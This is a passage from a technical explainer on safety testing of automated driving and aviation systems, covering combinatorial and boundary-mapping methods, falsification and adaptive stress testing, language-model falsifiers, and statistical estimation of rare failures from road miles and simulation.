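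Combinatorial testing is the usual way to reduce the number of runs. In its pairwise form, every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of each other parameter. Ten parameters with five values each have 1,125 such pairs, and one run includes 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can include them all. Testers report the share of pairs included as coverage, so a set of runs that includes 1,080 of the pairs has 96% pairwise coverage.

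Pairwise testing finds any failure that depends on only two of the listed values. But suppose the brake fails only when the fog is thickest, the road is slipperiest and the pedestrian wears reflective clothing. Those three parameters have 125 combinations, and a set of 40 runs can include at most 40 of them, so it will probably miss the failure even if it covers every pair of values. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 runs, which are easy to run in simulation but can still miss failures that need four conditions.

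Failures can also occur at values between those listed. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines covering arrays, the tables used in combinatorial testing, with extra tests at the edges of each parameter's intervals. The extra tests help if the system's behaviour changes at those edges, but the tester chose the edges, and the system's real limit may be elsewhere.

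A high pass rate on a combinatorial set is also a poor guide to performance in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy would be 94% on a test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, 86% with those numbers reversed, and 90.7% on a set that matched Germany's actual mix of pets. Because of how a pairwise set is constructed, thick fog appears in it about as often as clear air, regardless of how common fog is where the system will be used.

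Dividing the runs equally among types of scenario has a similar weakness, which *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) analyses. With 1,000 runs and ten types, each type gets 100. If all the failures belong to a type that makes up 1% of driving, equal shares are far better than random driving, which would give that type about ten runs. But equal shares are worse if the type makes up 30% of driving, because random driving would give it about 300. Testers rarely know in advance which case they are in, so it makes sense to use the early results to decide how to divide the later runs.

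### The boundary in the braking example

The automatic brake is a useful check on such methods, because a formula gives part of its boundary. During its reaction time t, a car at speed v travels a distance of vt. It then needs v²/(2μg) to brake. It stops in time if the sum is no more than the detection range d, the distance at which the system first detects the pedestrian. The highest safe speed is therefore

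v = μg × (√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t)

The limit is about 22 m/s, or 80 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a detection range of 50 metres and a friction coefficient of 0.64, the road twin's estimate after the rain. At that speed the car travels 11 metres before it begins to brake and 39 metres while braking.

On a chart with detection range along the bottom and speed up the side, the car stops in time at every point below a boundary line. The line starts at zero and climbs steeply, to 8.5 m/s at 10 metres and 13 m/s at 20 metres. It then flattens because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The limit is 22 m/s at 50 metres and 32 m/s at 100 metres, so doubling the detection range from 50 to 100 metres raises the limit by less than half.

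The twin estimates friction at between 0.55 and 0.73, so the limit at 50 metres could be anywhere between 20.7 and 23.4 m/s. A cautious tester would use 20.7 m/s.

The formula takes the detection range as given, but testers can only find that range by running the network.

### Finding the boundary with few runs

Boundary mapping begins by giving each run a score, which is more informative than a pass or fail. For the brake, the score could be the distance left between the stopped car and the pedestrian. A negative score shows how much more distance the car would have needed. The pass threshold, θ, is zero.

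After a few runs spread across the ranges, testers fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the simulator's score in conditions they have not run. A common choice is a Gaussian process, because it also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It assumes that similar conditions produce similar scores, and expresses the similarity of two conditions x and x′ with a function called a kernel, typically

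k(x, x′) = A² × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

A sets how widely the scores vary. The length scale ℓ sets how far a condition can change before the old result stops being informative, and each parameter has its own. The predicted score m(x) and its standard deviation s(x) are then, in the form that Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, use:

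m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector y holds the scores so far, k(x) holds the similarity of the new condition to each tested one, and K holds the similarities among the tested conditions. The term σ² accounts for random variation between identical runs, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the surrogate has data from only one run, in which the car stops with 25 metres to spare at 15 m/s. If A is 30 metres, ℓ is 5 m/s and there is no random variation, the surrogate predicts 15 metres to spare at 20 m/s, with a standard deviation of 24 metres. At 30 m/s the run has almost no effect on the prediction, which stays close to the starting assumption of zero, with a standard deviation of 30 metres.

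To choose the next run, testers want a condition whose predicted score is both near the threshold and uncertain. The "straddle" rule, which *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) traces to work from 2005, picks the condition with the highest value of

1.96 × s(x) − |m(x) − θ|

The same two numbers decide which conditions belong to the envelope. A condition is inside if its lower confidence bound, m(x) − 1.96 s(x), is at or above the threshold. It is outside if the upper bound, m(x) + 1.96 s(x), is below the threshold, and otherwise it stays unclassified. After several more runs, the braking example might look like this:

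| Speed (m/s) | Predicted distance left (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Lower to upper bound (m) | Straddle value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 2 | 21.1 to 28.9 | −21.1 | Inside |
| 21 | 5 | 2 | 1.1 to 8.9 | −1.1 | Inside |
| 22 | 1 | 2 | −2.9 to 4.9 | 2.9 | Unclassified |
| 24 | −8 | 6 | −19.8 to 3.8 | 3.8 | Unclassified |
| 30 | −37 | 8 | −52.7 to −21.3 | −21.3 | Outside |

Testers choose 24 m/s for the next run because the prediction there is much less certain, even though the prediction for 22 m/s is closer to the threshold. They add the new score, refit the surrogate and repeat. The procedure in *Adaptive Defective Area Identification in Material Surface* (2023) stops when it has classified every condition or used up its budget. Any condition still unclassified stays out of the envelope because the evidence does not yet support including it.

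Some methods classify less cautiously. The rule in *Active learning for level set estimation under input uncertainty and its extensions* (2019) also uses the bounds, but allows a small tolerance around the threshold. Inatsu and colleagues use only the predicted score, which would put 22 m/s inside the envelope. That is hard to defend for a brake, though it may be reasonable for their example of sorting good and bad areas of silicon for solar cells.

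The factor of 1.96 is also a choice. Inatsu's team show that a factor of 1 keeps the tests close to the boundary the surrogate predicts, while a factor of 10 spreads them almost evenly. They draw the factor at random for each run, with an average of about 1.25. The straddle rule also tends to place too many runs at the extreme ends of the ranges. The bounds apply to each condition separately, so they do not give 95% confidence in the whole map.

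### What surrogate studies have found

In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, an early test on driving, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) simulated a car with automatic braking that meets the end of a traffic jam in a bend. They varied only three parameters: the car's speed, the speed of the last car in the jam and the width of the radar's beam. Each run ended in a collision or no collision, so they used a version of the Gaussian process that predicts the probability of each outcome. They compared maps from different sets of 100 and 1,000 runs, but did not choose the runs adaptively.

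The boundaries from two sets of 100 runs differed by up to 4.5 units, and with 1,000 runs the difference fell to 1.25. These units mix km/h with degrees, so they have no direct physical meaning. The boundary was least certain near the ends of the ranges. The researchers treated the simulator's results as correct, so their uncertainty estimates don't include any error in the simulation.

The parameters can also be properties of the product. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) varied how precisely simulated cars could control their acceleration, and looked for the precision needed to keep hard braking rare among 20 vehicles. It limited the search to 20 runs.

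Awasthi and colleagues used a surrogate to look for failures, which is easier than mapping the boundary. Their grid of 1,331 runs had revealed two separate regions of failure, of 52 and 56 runs. In one the car left the road, and in the other its controller could not find an acceptable plan. Searches with a surrogate typically found at least one failure of each type in under 100 runs.

Some settings did badly, though. One greedy rule, which favoured conditions close to failures it had already found, missed one of the regions in five of ten searches. With all six parameters, one search took 472 runs to find the smaller region. The researchers knew a region had been missed only because they had already run the full grid, which testers who need a surrogate will not have done.

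### Holes in the map

A surrogate reduces the number of runs needed by assuming that a pass is evidence about similar conditions. Without that assumption, showing a 95% success rate would take 59 runs without a failure at every point on the map. The assumption is reasonable for braking distance, which changes smoothly with speed, but less safe for a neural network, which may fail in a small range of conditions even if it succeeds in those around it.

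Bulat and colleagues found something like this when they gradually moved a vending machine and two bins further into the road. TFv6, the best of the learned programs overall, would not pass in 20 of its 36 runs. This began in the easiest versions, where nothing stood in its lane. It passed cleanly every time only in the hardest version.

Runs of the same case can also differ. When the same researchers repeated one CARLA case five times with the same settings, they got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. A single failure inside a safe region may therefore be a rare event, a small unsafe area or a simulator error, and testers have to repeat the case to find out which.

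A surrogate with a long length scale will smooth over a narrow hole in the safe region. The straddle rule will then rarely choose a point there, because the surrogate predicts good performance with little uncertainty. Reserving some runs for random points inside the predicted safe region is a sensible precaution. If a hole that always causes failure fills 1% of that region, 100 random runs have a 63% chance of hitting it, and 300 have a 95% chance. Finding much smaller holes requires a deliberate search for failures.

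### Conditions and situations that are not on the map

Every map holds some conditions constant, often without anyone deciding to. When Awasthi's team varied only the two speeds and the distance, the program succeeded in 92% of runs. When they also varied wind, friction and lane position, it succeeded in 65%. These percentages are shares of a grid, not of real driving, and the two grids used different speeds. Still, strong wind and slippery roads, which the program's controller did not model, pushed the car off the road at speeds that had looked safe. The first map was correct for a dry, windless road, but it did not show the effect of ice.

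Some conditions are missing from the map because nobody thought they mattered. Bulat and his co-authors placed fourteen different objects at the roadside, each reaching half a metre into the lane and leaving about 8 metres free. TFv6 passed twelve of them cleanly in every run, including a trampoline and a playground slide. It did not pass the other two, a plastic chair and a vending machine, in two out of three runs each. A map with axes for the size and position of obstacles could not show this result. Testers could add an axis for the type of object, but they would have to suspect the problem first, just as somebody had to think of testing brakes with reflective jackets.

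Full coverage of the parameters also doesn't show whether the testers chose the right scenarios. Menzel and his co-authors noted that the standard ways of picking values generate test cases systematically but don't establish how much coverage is enough. The same parameter can have a different limit in another scenario. SimLingo needed only 2.44 metres of free width to pass cleanly between street barriers and a vending machine, the least of any program tested. Between two parked cars it needed 3.38 metres, the most of any.

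A system that succeeds in one type of situation may fail in another. TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs where parked cars blocked its way, but when it had to turn left across oncoming traffic, it waited in only 6 of the 29 cases where the gap between cars was too short.

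## Searching for edge cases that make the system fail

Falsification searches for a run in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement, whereas mapping the operating envelope spreads runs over conditions that the testers chose. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "disturbances" for everything the search can vary, such as wind, sensor noise and the behaviour of other road users. The search requires only a simulator, not knowledge of how the system works inside.

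### Turning a requirement into a number

Testers start with a requirement that a computer can check. For the automatic brake, it might be that the car always stays at least 1 metre from the pedestrian. As in boundary mapping, testers give each run a score. Here the score, called robustness, measures how close the run came to breaking the requirement. If d(t) is the distance to the pedestrian at time t, then

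robustness = the lowest value of d(t) − 1 during the run

A car that comes within 2.4 metres scores 1.4, one that comes within 1.2 metres scores 0.2, and one that comes within 0.3 metres scores −0.7, which is a failure. The first two runs both pass, but the second has a lower score, so an optimiser (a program that looks for the inputs with the lowest score) can try similar conditions next.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for writing such requirements and scoring them automatically. It adds "always", "eventually" and "until", with time limits, to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The score for "always" is the lowest value over the period, and the score for "eventually" is the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

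Corso and co-authors give an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. With h and v for the two separations, the rules give

robustness = the lowest value, during the encounter, of max(h − 500, v − 100)

Two aircraft that are 400 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically at their worst moment score 30, because they are 30 feet beyond the 100-foot vertical limit. Two that pass 900 feet apart at the same height score 400, because they are 400 feet beyond the 500-foot horizontal limit. The second pair looks 13 times safer, mainly because horizontal distances are larger. Dividing each difference by its limit changes the scores to 0.3 and 0.8, which makes the comparison fairer.

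The score depends on the exact terms of the requirement. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) use a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. One run peaked at 119.6 in that time and scored +0.42, although the car went over 120 shortly afterwards. Another reached 120.2 at the 20-second mark and scored −0.21, which counts as a failure. Some requirements produce scores that barely guide the search. When a requirement concerns which gear the car is in, many different runs get the same score, so an optimiser cannot use the score to find the ones closer to failure.

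### Random, evolutionary and Bayesian search

Random search draws the conditions for each run independently, without using the scores. It is simple and can run on many computers at once, but it finds rare failures slowly.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios and creates new ones from the most dangerous. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test how Autoware Mini, an open-source driving program, brakes for a pedestrian. Three numbers define a scenario: the car's speed, its distance from the pedestrian when the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's speed. The search first runs 20 scenarios spread across the ranges of these values and scores them, for example by the minimum distance between the car and the pedestrian. It then picks parents, favouring scenarios that came closest to a collision, and mixes their values, so parents with car speeds of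 15 and 18 m/s might produce a scenario at 17 m/s. Random changes to some of the values keep the population varied. The most dangerous scenarios carry over to the next round, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.

Bayesian search fits the same kind of surrogate that testers use for boundary mapping, but chooses the next run differently. One common rule picks the condition with the lowest plausible score, which is the predicted score minus a multiple of its standard deviation. In the earlier braking example, the mapping rule chose 24 m/s. With a multiple of 1.96, this rule would choose 30 m/s, because the lowest plausible score there is −52.7 metres.

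Bayesian search learns from every run, so it suits slow simulators with few parameters. Gaussian processes work poorly with many parameters or many runs, and a disturbance that changes over time has many parameters (a wind speed set every second for 50 seconds counts as 50). Evolutionary search can handle very large spaces, according to Corso's team, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst case.

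The advantage over random search varies widely from one requirement to another. Arjomandbigdeli and co-authors report results from a yearly competition in which each program gets ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs. On the speed requirement, random search failed in all ten attempts, while the best competing program needed 4.8 runs on average. On a requirement for a line of cars chasing one another, random search needed 28.5 runs and the best competing program needed 31.4.

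Every new search method should have to beat random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated a study in which a search based on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) had outperformed random tests of a driving program. The advantage disappeared once they removed a distortion caused by how the original study measured collisions. Their redesigned learning algorithm then did beat random search.

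Testers can also find more failures by spending less time on harmless scenarios. Sorokin's team trained a classifier to predict when a fast, crude simulator would give the same verdict as a slow, detailed one, and used the slow one only when their verdicts seemed likely to differ. In the same amount of time, this found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as running every test there.

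### Adaptive stress testing

These searches usually fix the whole run before it begins. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee of NASA and co-workers proposed in 2015, uses a learning algorithm that chooses a disturbance at every time step, after seeing the effect of the previous ones. The algorithm plays against the system under test, and its reward favours failures that could plausibly happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the total reward for a run as

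Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R, if the run ends in a failure

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − d, if it does not

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) of disturbance x in situation s, R is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, for example how close two aircraft came. The miss distance guides the algorithm towards failure. Once the algorithm has found a failure, only the probabilities matter. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying them, so the algorithm searches for the most likely path to failure.

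Suppose a brake fails if a pedestrian makes ten odd movements in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −23.0. The brake also fails if the pedestrian makes nine ordinary movements, each with a probability of 0.5, and then stumbles, with a probability of 0.001. Here the logarithms add up to −13.1, so the algorithm ranks this second sequence higher, as it is about 20,000 times as likely as the first.

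Lee's team first used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, was developing it to replace the older TCAS. The team received the prototypes as compiled software and could not see its internal state, so they let the algorithm choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, the algorithm could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it, then try a different continuation.

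The seeds determined how the simulated pilots flew, based on a statistical model of American radar data. The pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined by the 500-foot and 100-foot limits in the formula above. The team found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, plain random sampling found none.

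The details of the failures were more useful than their number. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb while above the other aircraft was below it when the climb began. In some three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

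Other failures happened only when a pilot swerved violently towards another aircraft at the last moment. Lee and co-authors considered these even less likely than their model implied, because the model left out the earlier traffic alerts that make real pilots more careful. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the search's estimates of how likely a failure is will be wrong too.

A variant of the method compares two versions of a system, which is useful when software changes after release. It runs both in parallel and rewards the search algorithm when only one version fails. Across 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS.

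### Metamorphic testing

All these methods need a requirement that says what counts as failure. When nobody can write one, testers can use metamorphic testing, which compares two of the system's answers, as in the earlier snow test. It needs only a relation that should hold between the answers when testers change the scene in a known way. If the steering angle is S(x) for an image x and S(x′) for the altered image, the relation might be

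|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 degree, a program that steers 4.0 degrees on a clear road and 4.3 degrees after the testers add snow passes. One that changes to 9 degrees fails, and at least one of its two answers must be wrong, provided the relation itself is right. A pass is weaker evidence, since both answers could be wrong in the same way.

For the automatic brake, a tester could change the pedestrian's jacket and require the braking point to stay nearly the same. Checking that relation would expose the problem with reflective clothing even if no one had suspected it, as long as the simulator can render such clothing properly.

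Zhang and colleagues used three relations, one of which was the snow test. Changing the background gave warning of 137 of the 196 crashes and narrowing the lane gave warning of 135, almost as many as the snow test. The older methods in their comparison look for unusual camera images, and the best of them gave warning of 108.

Zhang's team also report that 66% of the snow test's alarms were correct, against 37% for that older method. This comparison is misleading because they tried the snow test on 480 uneventful cases and the older method on 2,848. The snow test raised false alarms in 15% of uneventful cases. At that rate, it would have raised about 427 false alarms in 2,848 such cases, and only a quarter of its alarms would have been correct. It catches more crashes than the older method but raises false alarms at more than twice the rate in uneventful cases.

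### Edge cases from generative models

Language models can replace the optimiser. Arjomandbigdeli and co-authors gave OpenAI's gpt-5-mini the requirement, the names of the inputs and the results of recent runs, and asked it for the next input to try. The model ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements from the competition. On six of them, it found a failure on its first run in all ten attempts. It was limited to 100 runs, while the other programs were allowed 1,500.

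Much of this success came from using the meaning of the input names. To break a speed limit, the model proposed full throttle and no braking. When the researchers hid the input names from a smaller model, the average number of runs it needed for that task rose from 1.4 to 25.2. gpt-5-mini found no violations of four requirements, including two about gears, where the scores barely guide the search. On one neural-network controller, it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random search succeeded in all ten. Larger models generally did better in the study, so current ones may close some of these gaps.

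*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to write whole traffic scenarios. A "student" model places other cars on a grid of positions around the tested car and sets their speeds, and a stronger "teacher" model suggests a new strategy when the student stops making progress. In the CARLA simulator, 90.8% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for an evolutionary search and 64.0% for an earlier language-model method that gets no feedback from the simulator. The evolutionary search found more collisions per simulated hour (179 versus 136), but its results varied more. Which method is better depends on whether testers are short of runs or of simulated time.

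Diffusion models, which generate realistic data by gradually removing noise, can supply the traffic for driving simulations. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with ordinary traffic from such a model. A language model turns a description, such as a car cutting in at a short gap, into a Signal Temporal Logic requirement, and a program then changes the traffic as little as possible to meet it.

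The generator controls both the attacking car and the tested car. If it adjusts them together, the instruction to keep the tested car safe also makes the attacker move away, which cancels the attack. Zeng's team avoид this by first fixing the attack against a car that does not react, then calculating how the tested car could respond. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation the team could express with public data. The share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than with a conventional method tuned separately for each type.

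### What makes a failure useful

A search that produces thousands of worthless failures wastes the limited time engineers have to investigate them. A useful failure has to be physically possible, but a language model can describe impossible ones. *What Will Happen Next* (Hu, Chen et al., 2026) shows a model describing a car that has 5% of its battery left and can still drive 500 kilometres. A simulator rules out some of these errors because it calculates the motion itself, but it may allow others, and some simulated failures do not happen on a real track.

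Some events are possible but too implausible to matter. Adaptive stress testing addresses this by taking into account how probable events are. Corso and co-authors describe a simpler approach, which penalises the search whenever another driver breaks a traffic law. This can be too restrictive, since real drivers do break traffic laws and a driverless car has to cope when they do.

The failure should also be one that a competent driver or system could have avoided. The requirement "never crash" needs exceptions, according to slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America, such as when an oncoming car swerves across at the last moment. Zeng's team count a scenario as valid only if the tested car has a legitimate response once the attack becomes visible.

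Whether a crash is avoidable depends on what the system controls. In the braking example, the falsifier set the speed to 30 m/s, at which the car needs about 87 metres to stop. If fog hides the pedestrian until the car is 50 metres away, no emergency brake could prevent the collision, so the failure can't be used to judge the braking software. The same crash would be a real failure for a driverless car, which controls its own speed and should have slowed down in the fog.

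Ghazal and co-authors count a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the two seconds before it, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough room ahead to stop. At 20 m/s, their formula puts the room needed to stop at 32.3 metres. By this measure, 40% of the collisions were avoidable in one set of tests and 80% in another that used a different rule for the car's speed. They call this measure weak evidence, since the car may not have been able to reach the free space in time.

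Finally, each failure should differ from those already found. A search that rewards only low scores tends to keep finding the same weakness, as in *Teach-to-Crash*'s example of a model that keeps producing near-identical cut-ins. Ghazal's team measure variety by listing the position and approximate speed of every other car at each step and comparing the lists. If two scenarios have four entries each and share three, two of the five distinct entries appear in only one list, so the scenarios differ by 2/5, or 0.4. This measure doesn't account for why the tested car crashed, so two very different scenarios may expose the same software fault. Engineers usually have to group failures by cause themselves, as Lee's team did with the near-collisions.

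### What a search cannot establish

A single failure proves that the simulated system can break the requirement, but a search that finds none does not prove that the system always meets it. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) notes that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every system. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where Lee's team found no near-collision, the algorithm may have missed one, or none may have been possible.

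Testers can at least report how thoroughly they searched. One measure in Corso's survey, called dispersion, is the radius of the largest region that contains no test. If testers have tried speeds of 10, 14 and 22 m/s, the largest gap is around 18 m/s and has a radius of 4 m/s. A smaller radius is better, but any remaining gap can still contain a failure. A long search by several methods is also better evidence than a short search by one, especially if those methods quickly find faults engineers have planted.

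The number of failures also doesn't show how often they would happen in use. The 90.8% collision rate in *Teach-to-Crash* is for scenarios that two language models designed to cause collisions, and a car might not encounter any of them in a year. Similarly, Lee's team found 39% more near-collisions that happened only with TCAS than happened only with ACAS X, but this doesn't measure how much safer ACAS X is. To measure that, the FAA had a separate simulation of 75 million encounters, in which the risk of a near-collision was 17% lower with ACAS X.

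## Estimating how often rare failures happen

The most direct way to find out how often a system fails is to use it and count the failures, but for the worst failures this takes an enormous amount of use. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the think tank RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The benchmark was the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

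### Counting failures on the road

Suppose the probability of a death is F on each mile, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher than F once it has driven so many death-free miles that a car with a rate of exactly F would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F at 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. With F at 0.05, the same formula gives 59, the number of failure-free runs the automatic brake needed. When F is small, 3/F is a good approximation of n.

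This is the best case, because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles and a second raises it to about 578 million. Meeting the requirement also supports only the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving any improvement.

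When they wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to a post by Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, it passed 275 million in early July.

However, those miles included at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of a Waymo, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. The crash report to NHTSA describes the Waymo as slowing to turn while it gave way to a pedestrian. The Waymo was apparently not at fault, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so the requirement is at least 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths statistically.

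Even 435 million miles would not establish how Waymo compares with the national benchmark. The formula assumes that F is the same on every mile, but Waymo's total combines many software releases. The benchmark also includes motorways and rural roads, whereas most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets.

Less serious crashes are common enough to compare with those of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 imply about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. A lower death rate is therefore likely, but the reduction in deaths could be larger or smaller than the reduction in injuries.

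Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that anyone developing an autonomous car would take precautions that give some confidence in it beforehand. A more realistic question is therefore how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose the car's death rate must be either half the human rate or double it, and engineers are 90% sure from earlier evidence that it is half. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 98% sure. If they had started at 50%, they would have reached only 84%. The result depends heavily on the earlier evidence, much of which has to come from simulation.

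### Counting failures in simulation

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, draws each run at random from a model of normal use and counts the failures. If the failure probability is p and there are N runs, the typical error as a share of the true value is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

If each of N simulation runs fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If a brake fails in one run in a million, that takes about 100 million runs. At one minute a run, a thousand computers would need about 70 days.

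Road testing has the same problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence would require 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but plain simulation does not make failures more frequent.

### Importance sampling

Most of those 100 million runs are uneventful. Importance sampling replaces many of them with dangerous ones, then corrects the average for having done so. Each run x gets a weight, which is its probability in real use, P(x), divided by its probability in the test, Q(x):

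estimated failure probability = (1/N) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the failed runs

Suppose a driverless car fails only after a dangerous cut-in, in which another car moves into its lane just ahead. This happens in one run in 10,000 (a probability of 0.0001), and the tested car then fails 1% of the time, so the overall failure probability is one in a million. If testers include a cut-in in half of the runs, each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The expected results are:

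| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Runs with a dangerous cut-in | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Sum of weights ÷ runs | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

Both methods simulate the same number of cut-ins and have a relative error of about 10%, but importance sampling needs 5,000 times fewer runs because it leaves out nearly all the uneventful ones.

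Testers could save another 10,000 runs by including a cut-in every time, but they would learn nothing about failures in ordinary driving. Even 10,000 ordinary runs are a weak check. If the car also failed once in every 100,000 ordinary runs, these failures would be ten times as common as those after cut-ins, yet testers would have a 90% chance of seeing none. If one did appear, it would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold.

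Importance sampling saves the most runs when testers already know what causes failures, but if they are wrong about the causes, it can give a precise estimate that is far too low. Failures in ordinary driving are a concern. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

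Testers can also start from crashes that have already happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method doesn't require testers to guess which situations are dangerous, but it leaves out the kinds of crashes that only driving software would cause.

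### When the exposure model is wrong

The figure of 0.0001 for cut-ins comes from an exposure model, not from the simulation. If dangerous cut-ins are actually three times as common, the true failure probability is three in a million, but the 20,000 runs still give an estimate of about one in a million with a relative error of 10%. Two million runs would reduce that error to 1%, but the estimate would still be a third of the true value. More runs cannot reveal the mistake, because every run is weighted by the same wrong figure.

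If the testers discover the mistake, they can correct it without rerunning anything. The car still fails after 1% of dangerous cut-ins, so they only have to change the weight from 0.0002 to 0.0006.

Testers can learn how often dangerous cut-ins happen by recording real traffic, which takes far less driving than counting failures. If each run represents one mile, a million miles of recordings should contain about 100 dangerous cut-ins, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 10%. Recording 100 failures would take 100 million miles. If the simulated failure probability also has an error of 10%, the combined error is about 14%. That figure excludes errors in the simulator itself, which testers try to correct with real trials.

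"Dangerous cut-in" covers a range of gaps and speeds, and the frequency of the worst combinations is the hardest to estimate. For *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded traffic. That is enough to describe a typical cut-in, but a kind that accounts for one in 10,000 would appear about once, and an estimate of its frequency could easily be several times too high or too low. If the car fails mainly in cut-ins of that kind, the estimated failure rate will be just as uncertain.

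Crash rates differ between districts, so Waymo adjusts its human crash benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Rates also rise late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for that because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages.

The tested car's behaviour also affects exposure. Drivers cut in more often ahead of a car that leaves a large gap, and they are more likely to move into a car that lingers in their blind spot. Testers who give every car the same number of cut-ins will miss this difference. Liu's team therefore simulate whole trips, in which dangerous situations arise partly from what the tested car does.

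### Splitting

Splitting, also called the multilevel method, needs a score of the kind used in falsification, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, but testers do not have to know in advance which events lead to failure. Suppose one run in 100 brings the car within 10 metres of a pedestrian, one in 100 of those brings it within 2 metres, and one in 100 of those ends in contact. The probability of contact is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

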